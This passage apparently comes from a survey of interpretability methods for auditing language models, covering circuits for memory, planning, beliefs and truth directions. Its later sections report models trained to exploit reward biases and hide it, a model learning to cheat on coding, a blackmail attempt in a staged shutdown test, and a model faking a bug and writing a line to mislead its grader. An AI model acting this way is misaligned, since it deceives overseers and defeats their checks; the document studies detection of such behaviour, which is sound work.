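Annotating 100,000 graphs by hand, at one to two hours each, would take 100,000 to 200,000 hours, or 50 to 100 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. At Patel and colleagues' prices, a language model could annotate them for $5,000 to $60,000, excluding the cost of computing the graphs. The price would probably be higher, because Patel and colleagues used prompts only a sentence or two long, and a graph for the 900th token of a reply covers many more positions.

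Someone would still have to read the results. Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, used another language model to select the 10 most interesting, and found two worth presenting. At the same rate of selection, the team would have 1,000 graphs to check. Because the program chooses its groups separately for each prompt, "quiet appliances" in one graph and "low noise" in another may refer to different features.

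The team could save a lot of work by tracing only the tokens where the reply could have gone differently, such as the brand name. But if the recommendation follows from an earlier sentence about quietness, the preference may have had its effect 200 tokens before the brand name, when the assistant chose "quietness" over "price".

To find out why the assistant wrote "quietness", the team also needs the graph for that word and must connect the two graphs. Chance can affect the word too, because systems often pick at random among several likely tokens. The team could test how much of the effect passes through the text by replacing the sentence about quietness with one about price and letting the assistant continue. If the assistant still recommends the Halden, the sentence was not essential to the recommendation.

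### Circuits for an agent's memory

This is harder in an agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Each step may have its own prompt, and the only link between two steps may be a stored note. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) studies a memory system called mem0, which uses the model to extract facts from a conversation (Write), decide whether to add, change or delete stored facts (Manage), and answer later questions from them (Read). In one example, a small model overwrites a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, and nobody notices the error until a later answer is wrong.

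The researchers traced Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and two Gemma 3 models. They made 200 graphs per operation for each model, 3,600 in total. Each prompt covered a single operation and ended just before the word they wanted to explain, such as "ADD" or "DELETE". This made the circuits comparable across operations and model sizes. For Write, the graphs therefore cover only the start of a stored fact.

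They then counted how often each feature appeared across the 200 graphs. To test the ten most important features, they removed these features on new examples and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed, compared with removing random features from the same layers. The table shows the difference for the Qwen models.

| Parameters | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
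| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, only Manage had a detectable circuit. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route facts before they can reliably extract or use them. The Gemma models showed the same order. But the smallest Qwen model also had a Write circuit when tested with a second memory system, A-MEM, which requires keywords and tags instead of sentences. The order therefore seems to depend partly on the output format. The smallest model also answered 34% of the questions correctly without a detectable Read circuit, so it must have used something the method missed, possibly attention, which the researchers kept frozen.

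The lower numbers for the larger models don't necessarily mean their circuits matter less. Removing 100 features instead of 10 raised the Write figure for the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.224 to 0.358 but hardly changed it for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model apparently spreads the work over more features. If this trend continues, short lists of recurring features will explain less as models grow.

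In models with at least 4 billion parameters, Write and Read share a group of late-layer features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers copied the activity of these features from one Read prompt into another. This changed the model's top prediction in 110 of 200 cases, but never to the first prompt's answer. The features seem to affect how the model uses its context without storing the answer. This is some evidence that separate steps of an agent can rely on the same mechanism.

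Mao and colleagues also used the circuits to identify which operation caused a wrong answer. They reran the final Read step, removed the features typical of each operation in turn, and attributed the error to the operation whose removal lowered the answer's probability most. This method identified the correct operation in 76.2% of 193 failures in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full record. The difference is about six failures, and the correct labels came partly from a language model that agreed with people only 79% to 84% of the time. It is also unclear why an error during Write should be detectable from the features in a later Read step.

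If the Halden assistant had such a memory, its preference might act only during Write. A user could ask for a quiet coffee machine, and the assistant could store the note "User prefers Halden". Weeks later, it might recommend the Halden because of that note, and a graph of the recommendation would look the same as one from an honest assistant. To find the preference, the team would have to trace the step that wrote the note, which would be possible only if the company had kept the original conversation.

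## Circuits for planning and for tracking beliefs

If the Halden assistant chooses a brand before writing the argument for it, some internal state has to represent that brand while the model is still writing other words. Researchers have found states of roughly this kind that represent the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. They have also traced how a model keeps track of what the characters in a story know. Both cases are more abstract than copying a name or recalling a capital city.

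### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph for "rabbit", important parts were at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features there for the sound of "grab it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line first and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

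The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the same rabbit features promoted features for comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rabbit features, Haiku wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. Steering changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This figure counts only last words, so it doesn't measure how well the rest of the line leads up to them. A poem about a chatbot ended with "who tried to be helpful and green", which makes little sense.

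The graph traces at least part of the computation, because it connects the planned word both to the ending and to a word before it. It doesn't explain why later attention heads read from the line break, since the method keeps attention fixed. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. The 70% figure doesn't settle which, because it measures how Haiku responds to an inserted plan.

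Lindsey and colleagues also mention earlier evidence of planning in networks that play games. Researchers know what a plan in a game is for because they know the game's objective in advance. They can work out the purpose of a plan in a couplet from the rhyme, but the team studying the Halden assistant would have to discover what the assistant's plans are for.

### Planning one word ahead

Many claims that language models plan rest on probes that predict later words from earlier activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model has no need to plan. They require two things:

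- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the planned word.

For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be only forward planning, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called.

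They also show that a probe can mislead by predicting what a model will write from activations that mostly don't determine it. Following an earlier study, they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at almost every layer. They then replaced that token's activations at all layers with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. In every model they patched, the story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time.

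For their main test, Hanna and Ameisen used five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To correctly continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to anticipate the noun before it writes "an". All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest never did. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures. In a similar task with "is" and "are", small models worked out how many dogs were left and then wrote "there are 1 dog".

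The researchers traced these answers with transcoders. They found features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", at the last word of the prompt. These noun features activate features for writing "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect on sentences that need "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

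A simpler explanation is that an "accountant" feature directly raises the logit of "an" because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features again but froze all other features, so that only direct effects remained. These effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, as the graph suggested.

This is good evidence that the method traced a plan, but the plan covers only two words, and the prompts are definitions with a single expected answer. The mechanism was also missing in a closely related task. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they had few features for the planned noun, and changing those features had little effect. The researchers think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that matter most for training loss.

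The noun features don't look like plans either, since the "accountant" feature seems to represent accountants in general, whether or not the model is about to mention one. To tell a planned word from a topic of conversation, an auditor therefore has to trace what each feature affects as well as read the list of active features.

### Do smaller models plan their couplets?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for longer plans by having the Qwen models complete 985 couplets. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. In its circuit, features at the end of the first line represent the sound to match, but the model writes much of the second line without using them. Near the end of the second line, other features direct attention back to that sound and carry information about it to the current position.

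When the researchers replaced the sound features with those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original lines and the lines written with the new sound, then had the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets, so the changed words leading up to the rhyme didn't make it more likely.

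The 14-billion-parameter model showed some hints of shorter plans. In a minority of couplets, it had features for a particular ending, such as "night", before it wrote the phrase "in the night". The researchers also activated features like this while the model continued simple children's stories. At most 10% of the continuations contained the feature's word, made sense and had wording adapted to that word.

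A second study, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), found much more planning. It tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen 3 models, without using transcoders. For each pair of rhymes, the researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines with the target rhyme, subtracted the average for the other rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at the end of a new first line. Except for the models worst at rhyming, the models then produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme.

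They test for backward planning by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the second line was written towards a rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often than chance, even with the first line gone. All the models did. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates. For example, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters ended one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" when it wasn't steered, and with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when it was steered towards "-ight".

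The tests differ enough that both results could be right. Maar and colleagues test whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen compare two lines while still steering the model towards the new rhyme, and the steering could hide a small contribution from the line itself. But the averages Maar and colleagues use come from lines ending in words like "night" and "light", so they may contain a topic as well as a sound. A line about sunlight could easily end in "light" without any planning. The evidence for backward planning in small models is therefore weaker than the evidence for forward planning, and the Haiku couplet is still the clearest example.

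Maar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 2. Two attention heads read from the last word of the first line and from the line break. In tests on four couplets, copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into a normal one recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The same heads contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question, so an auditor who monitored only these heads would miss other kinds of planning.

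A planned rhyme steers the output towards one outcome, as a goal does, but only until the end of the line. It also gives researchers a particular word to trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers looking for a hidden goal could start from a broader action, such as making a certain suggestion. They would first find a direction in activation space that represents the action, then trace what activates it. For the Halden assistant, this would avoid having to choose one token that reveals the bias, but the quality of the trace would depend on how well the direction represents the action.

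### What a story character believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested language models on short stories with two characters and two containers. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer questions such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", or write "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing. The main experiments used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and the team also studied Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion.

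According to their account, the model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which represents whether it came first or second among its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The model then copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", which also holds the drink's own ID.

When the model reads the question, it also copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. This second copy is a pointer, and the copy stored at "coffee" is an address. Because they match, attention from the last token goes to "coffee" and retrieves the ID "second drink", which is stored next to the address. The researchers call this a lookback. In another lookback, the model uses "second drink" as the pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

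This arrangement suits a model that reads a story before the question. The model can store the information with an address and look it up later, rather than prepare an answer to every possible question.

Prakash and colleagues tested the account with interchange interventions, activation patches for which a proposed algorithm predicts the exact answer. In a second version of the story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers ran the model on both versions and copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. When they did this after layer 56 of the model's 80 layers, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the activations at the last token contain the drink itself.

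At layers 34 to 52, the same operation consistently produced "beer", which is the wrong answer to both versions. The account predicts this error because, at those layers, the last token contains only the pointer. The pointer means "first drink" in the second version, and the first drink in the original story is beer. This is strong evidence for the account, because it's hard to think of another mechanism that would give the same wrong answer.

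Further interventions showed where the earlier steps happen. The IDs are at the words for the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34, and at the words for the drinks in layers 33 to 38.

Some stories add that one character can see what the other does. If Carla can watch Bob, she should know about the beer. The researchers found a third lookback, which connects the sentence about who can see whom with the question. Replacing the activations of that sentence made the model treat a character as aware of the other's drink only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question worked only after layer 31. In between, they had to replace both, as expected if a pointer must match an address. The results are consistent with this lookback retrieving the ordering ID of the character being watched, but tests on stories with two characters are not enough to confirm it.

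The experiments trace this computation in large models. They locate the information by token and layer but don't identify the attention heads that move it. The prompts follow a fixed template, and the researchers used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly. They report that the mechanism also works in BigToM, an existing collection of stories about what people believe.

The model attributes this belief to Carla and need not hold it itself. Most of the mechanism isn't specific to beliefs, since the first two lookbacks could also answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" Only the third depends on what a character can know. Each container is also filled only once, so the characters either know what it holds or don't. A false belief, such as Anna's that her key is in the drawer, would be a harder test.

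### Truth directions

Most research on what a model itself represents as true concerns truth directions. Researchers collect the activations for many true and false statements and look for a direction that separates them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. The same direction can separate "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome", and pushing activations along it makes a model more likely to continue a text truthfully. But the direction can shift when a statement contains "not", and a model's answers sometimes don't match what it indicates.

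Neither result shows how a model computes the direction or why learning to predict text would produce one. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that false statements tend to occur together, so recognising one helps predict the next. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent.

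To see how a model could use this, they trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens, such as a country, a capital, another country and another capital. In a share ρ of the sequences, both capitals are right, and in the rest both are random. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is reduces the loss on the last token by

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

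which is largest when half the sequences are true.

The trained model compares what the text claims with what it has memorised. After "France", attention adds the memorised capital to the stream and subtracts the country. After the name of a city, it does the reverse, adding the country that the city belongs to and subtracting the city. If all the weights are 1, the sum after "France, Rome" is

−*France* + *Paris* + *Italy* − *Rome*.

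These four vectors are perpendicular, so their sum has length 2. After "France, Paris", the sum is −*France* + *Paris* + *France* − *Paris*, which is zero.

The normalisation step turns this difference into confidence by rescaling the whole stream to a fixed length. After a true statement, the comparison leaves nothing behind, so the memorised capital of the second country takes up a larger share of that length and gets a higher probability. After a false statement, the comparison leaves terms that take up part of the length, and one of them, *Paris*, scores as high as the right answer. Normalisation makes true and false statements separable by a single direction here, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the direction doesn't exist without it. In training, the model first memorised the pairs and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

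The team has therefore traced how a truth direction arises and what it does, but in a toy model with artificial four-token sequences. They also report that false statements early in a text bias the later predictions of larger, pretrained language models. The same mechanism could plausibly explain this bias, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

Even in the toy model, the direction may not represent a belief. "True" here means whatever is most common in the training data, so a myth repeated in most texts would count as true. The model also uses the direction to predict how reliable the rest of the text will be, which is closer to an opinion about the author. The memorised link between France and Paris may be the better candidate for a belief, since the model compares the text against it.

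*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) shows how narrow such a direction can be. It took truth directions from arithmetic in four language models and checked them separately at each layer, because a direction that works at one layer may mean nothing at another. It then tested the directions on groups of statements about one another's truth. When the chain of dependence had a firm starting point, the directions separated true from false with scores of 0.69 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the statements depended on each other in a circle, the scores were 0.44 to 0.51. The models may not have worked out the answers to the circular cases, or may have represented them in some other way.

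A truth direction could help tell apart the two Halden assistants, which recommend the same coffee machine although one was misled by faked reviews and the other knows about the machine's faults. The outside team could have each assistant read "The Halden is reliable" and check on which side of the direction the statement falls. But the evidence for truth directions is strongest for simple facts that appear often in the training data, and claims about one coffee machine are rare. Even a clear difference between the assistants would not show that either one uses the measured information when it recommends the machine.

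## Looking for a model's own goals

Nobody knows what goals an ordinary language model has, if any, so researchers can't check whether a method has identified them correctly. Instead, they train a known goal into a model and test whether the method can recover it. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The Halden assistant would be one if it existed. Real model organisms provide the best evidence so far that a goal can leave readable traces inside a model, but most of that evidence comes from methods that read or change an internal state without tracing the computation that produces and uses it.

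### A model with a hidden objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as human raters would. If the reward model is biased, say towards recipes that contain chocolate, the chatbot can raise its score by exploiting the bias. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it does so. Four teams then investigated the model in an exercise that compared access to its internals with access to its replies alone.

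Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They first trained Llama on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. Next, they sampled several replies to each of many prompts, counted how many biases each reply exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring replies to the two lowest. They left five biases out of this stage. Finally, they had Claude question the model to try to get a confession, and trained the model to prefer replies that revealed nothing. This last stage fits the objective, because one of the biases in the documents is that reward models give extremely low scores to replies admitting that flaws in training affect a chatbot's behaviour.

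The finished model puts population figures in brackets after the names of countries, writes numbers with needless decimals, recommends films and urges users to vote. It also exploits the five biases that the second stage left out, which it could have learned about only from the documents. It is therefore reasonable to say that the model has a goal under the working definition, since a model with 46 separate habits would not be expected to pick up five more from a description. The documents seem to have supplied beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the later training a tendency to act on those beliefs. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring replies, it did not exploit the five new biases. Similar training data can therefore produce a goal or something closer to a set of habits, depending on the training method.

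Asking the finished model about its objective doesn't work, because the last stage of training taught it to resist such questions. Indirect prompts did somewhat better on Anthropic's original model. It revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Both methods failed almost completely on the Llama version.

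Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model's activations with an SAE that Goodfire had trained on ordinary Llama. They added up each feature's activity at the token that marks the assistant's turn, across all the second-stage prompts, and inspected the top 20 features. One is active where the model exploits a bias, whether by quoting a population or by recommending a film, and also on the documents about the biases. We would expect this pattern if a shared state were behind many different behaviours.

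The evidence covers only when the feature is active, though, and an auditor could easily overlook the feature. In ordinary Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and also to text about machine learning, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well move on. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing exercise with their version, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

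It is also hard to say how much an SAE adds beyond a plain search of the training data. The interpretability audit of the original model used an SAE trained on the synthetic documents. A feature from that SAE could lead an auditor to passages about reward models, but an auditor with the documents could also find them by searching for the right words. Goodfire's SAE was not trained on the documents, so the feature in Llama is better evidence that an SAE can contribute something of its own. But the researchers ranked the features using prompts from the model's own training, which an outside team might not have.

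### Persona features

Training can also change a model's behaviour much more broadly than the developer intended. Earlier researchers had finetuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on code with security holes, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by finetuning models on bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

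The OpenAI team looked for what had changed inside the model by comparing its activations before and after finetuning, a method called model diffing. Anthropic likens this to the tools that let a programmer review the 50 changed lines of a program instead of reading a million.

The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and finetuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity increased most after finetuning. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token, and graded the replies. They selected the ten features that produced the most misaligned replies with no more than 10% of replies incoherent.

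The strongest of the ten features, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original model produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

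The toxic persona feature also provided an early warning of misalignment. When the team finetuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. Finetuning on bad advice would then strengthen a villain, because a villain is more likely to give such advice, and this would also bring out the character's other behaviour. This is plausible, and the phrase "bad boy persona" did appear in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that the team rewarded for bad answers. But steering can't confirm all of this explanation. It shows that later layers turn this direction into malicious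 replies, but it doesn't show what in the finetuned weights makes the feature active when someone asks about money, or which heads and neurons carry its effect to the output.

The OpenAI team says a deeper investigation, "perhaps at the level of circuits", may be needed. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) later applied attribution to SAE features in misaligned replies.

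It is also doubtful whether a persona is a goal. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. Each finetuned model misbehaved in its own way, and none matched the effect of any single feature. Their behaviour looks more like a blend of characters than the result of a state that steers towards one outcome.

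The search also started from a known problem. The team chose prompts that bring out misbehaviour and graded the replies for it, which an auditor can't do for a goal that nobody suspects. As a partial remedy, they repeated the first step using only the finetuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would then have to read 100 descriptions and decide which look worrying.

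A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), shows how much that decision matters. Its comparison cancels out changes caused only by the subject of the training data, which is the kind of control the Halden team would want. But after ranking the features, the researchers select among them by hand, giving priority to descriptions that mention jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or mockery, so they would leave out a feature for quiet kitchen appliances.

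### Reading activations as words

If an auditor already knows what to look for, a probe may be enough. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that feature dictionaries have generally not beaten simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. But nobody can train a probe for an unknown goal. Two methods from 2026 instead translate activations into words, without anyone specifying which words to expect.

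Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the residual stream at one token would affect the stream after the last layer, at that token and at every later one. The result is a matrix,

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*),

where *h*(*t*) is the stream at token *t* in the layer under study, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The average runs over many tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J* and convert the result into scores for words, just as the model does after its last layer. The top words are the ones that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication and treats every layer as if it used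 the same coordinates as the last.

The researchers use the term "workspace" for the states that the lens picks up, after a neuroscience theory that the brain shares a small amount of information among many processes. They applied the lens to Anthropic's original hidden-objective model and looked at the top 25 words at the start of its replies. "Reward" and "bias" appeared consistently, even for prompts like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the objective. The logit lens did not show either word in the model with the objective.

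One of the Halden team's main obstacles is that patching between two prompts can't isolate a goal that is active on both. The J-lens avoids this problem because it can read the goal from a single prompt. An auditor who didn't already know the goal could still easily miss it, because most of the top words were ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt". The auditor would have to notice that "reward" and "bias" were out of place, perhaps by comparing the model with a baseline.

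The readout also doesn't show that this state makes the model add chocolate to the banana bread recipe. Showing that would require tracing the state's effects from the start of the reply to the ingredient list. Attribution graphs are meant for this kind of tracing, and Lindsey and colleagues included a model with a hidden goal among their case studies. But a graph that holds attention fixed wouldn't explain why an attention head at the ingredient list reads from the start of the reply.

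A second model organism shows why the difference between presence and cause matters. Anthropic trained a model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of this model's replies, but almost never did so for a baseline model. These words were already prominent after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so the lens may have picked up what the model had learned about cheating as well as any disposition to cheat. The lens showed no signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only everyday conversation would have found nothing.

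The paper's best causal evidence concerns a belief. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The model sometimes recognises the scenario as a test, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-lens before it replies. When the researchers removed the directions for these words from the activations, the share of replies that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. So a state representing "this is a test" affects what the model does, though the model still refused on ethical grounds in most runs. The lens also showed "leverage" and "threat", but these are weaker evidence of a plan, because a summary of the emails might use the same words.

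The basic J-lens has directions only for single tokens. A brand name like "Halden" could well be split into two or three tokens, and the lens would then have no direction for it. The paper also warns that well-practised behaviour may not pass through the workspace at all.

The other method produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

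‖*h* − reconstructor(verbalizer(*h*))‖²,

so a text is good if it contains what the reconstructor needs. The finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore started by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, and added a penalty to keep the writing understandable. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French. These changes hardly affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

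The explanations still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General themes were more often right than specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often right than claims that appeared once. But the researchers could check only claims about the model's input text. An auditor cares about claims about what the model is trying to do, and there is no comparable record to check those against.

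They addressed this by editing explanations and observing the effect. In one test, a system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. They took the explanation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't name any number, so it probably changed something like a belief about the reward, from which the answer follows.

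Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the hidden-objective model. These agents found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data. Neither the agents nor the NLA had seen the documents about reward models, so searching the data can't explain that success.

### Audits of models in use

Anthropic has used both methods on models it was about to release. Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the model switched languages, the NLA explanations kept referring to a user whose first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to look for a particular mistake in the training data, which they found. Some foreign prompts had been translated into English, but their replies were still in the original language.

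Another case shows how reading a model's state and tracing a circuit can work together. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph then showed that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question and relied more on that answer than on the calculator's. A researcher with only the explanations might have reported that the model planned to deceive the user. The graph supports a more ordinary account, in which the model gave its own answer more weight and registered the mismatch as it wrote.

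The J-lens produced similar leads in the same audit. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in some software and switched to inventing one. "Panic" appeared in the readout just as it switched, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything that suggested deception. Opus 4.6's system card, the safety report released with the model, also drew on SAE features, but according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), these features remain unwieldy for reading whole transcripts.

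The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, contains the example that comes closest to a hidden objective. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros (shortcuts that run a stored series of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA explanations described the line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

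### Planted goals and accidental ones

Nobody planted that behaviour, which makes it more relevant than a model organism's but harder to interpret. Anyone can see the false line, but the explanation adds a motive, and there is no list of the model's real motives to check it against. A single trick also doesn't show that the model steers towards high grades across many tasks.

When researchers plant a goal in a model, they know the right answer, but the goal may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that even on the first few tokens of random text, the difference between a model's activations before and after narrow finetuning revealed what the finetuning had been about. They suspect that this happens because the models overfit their narrow data. When they mixed ordinary text into the training, the traces largely disappeared. Developers train real products on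 very mixed data, so a method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may have detected a trace that those products would lack.

The OpenAI team lists similar reasons for caution about its own result. The finetuning was brief, the misbehaviour was obvious, and the change towards villainy was probably among the most noticeable changes in the model. It was also easy to undo, since 35 steps of training on secure code brought a model misaligned by training on insecure code almost back to normal. A goal that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might be spread more widely, and there might be no earlier copy of the model that lacks it.

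Another problem is that the documents used to create the hidden objective explicitly describe reward models and their biases, so it isn't surprising that a method that translates activations into words finds "reward" and "bias". A model that learned to exploit its reward model through trial and error might never have been trained on a description of what it was doing. Its tendency could consist of many small adjustments, like the rules for subtraction, with no single word for any of them.

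The language mix-up in Opus 4.6 is the best counterexample so far. It arose by accident in a large model with varied training, an NLA pointed to the cause, and the training data confirmed it. But switching to Russian is easy to notice and had a single source. A hidden goal might have no visible symptom to prompt an investigation and no faulty batch of data to explain it.

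## The dispute over whether circuit analysis scales

Nobody has yet traced a goal in a language model the way Gao and colleagues traced the closing of a quotation mark, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track towards something like a highly accurate MRI scan of an AI model. A month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) advised planning on the assumption that the approach won't work. That December, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the attempt.

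Researchers who disagree about whether circuit analysis scales are partly arguing about different questions. One is whether a model's behaviour has an explanation short enough for people to use. Another is whether anyone could find that explanation with an acceptable amount of effort. A third is whether developers need such an explanation to make models safe.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

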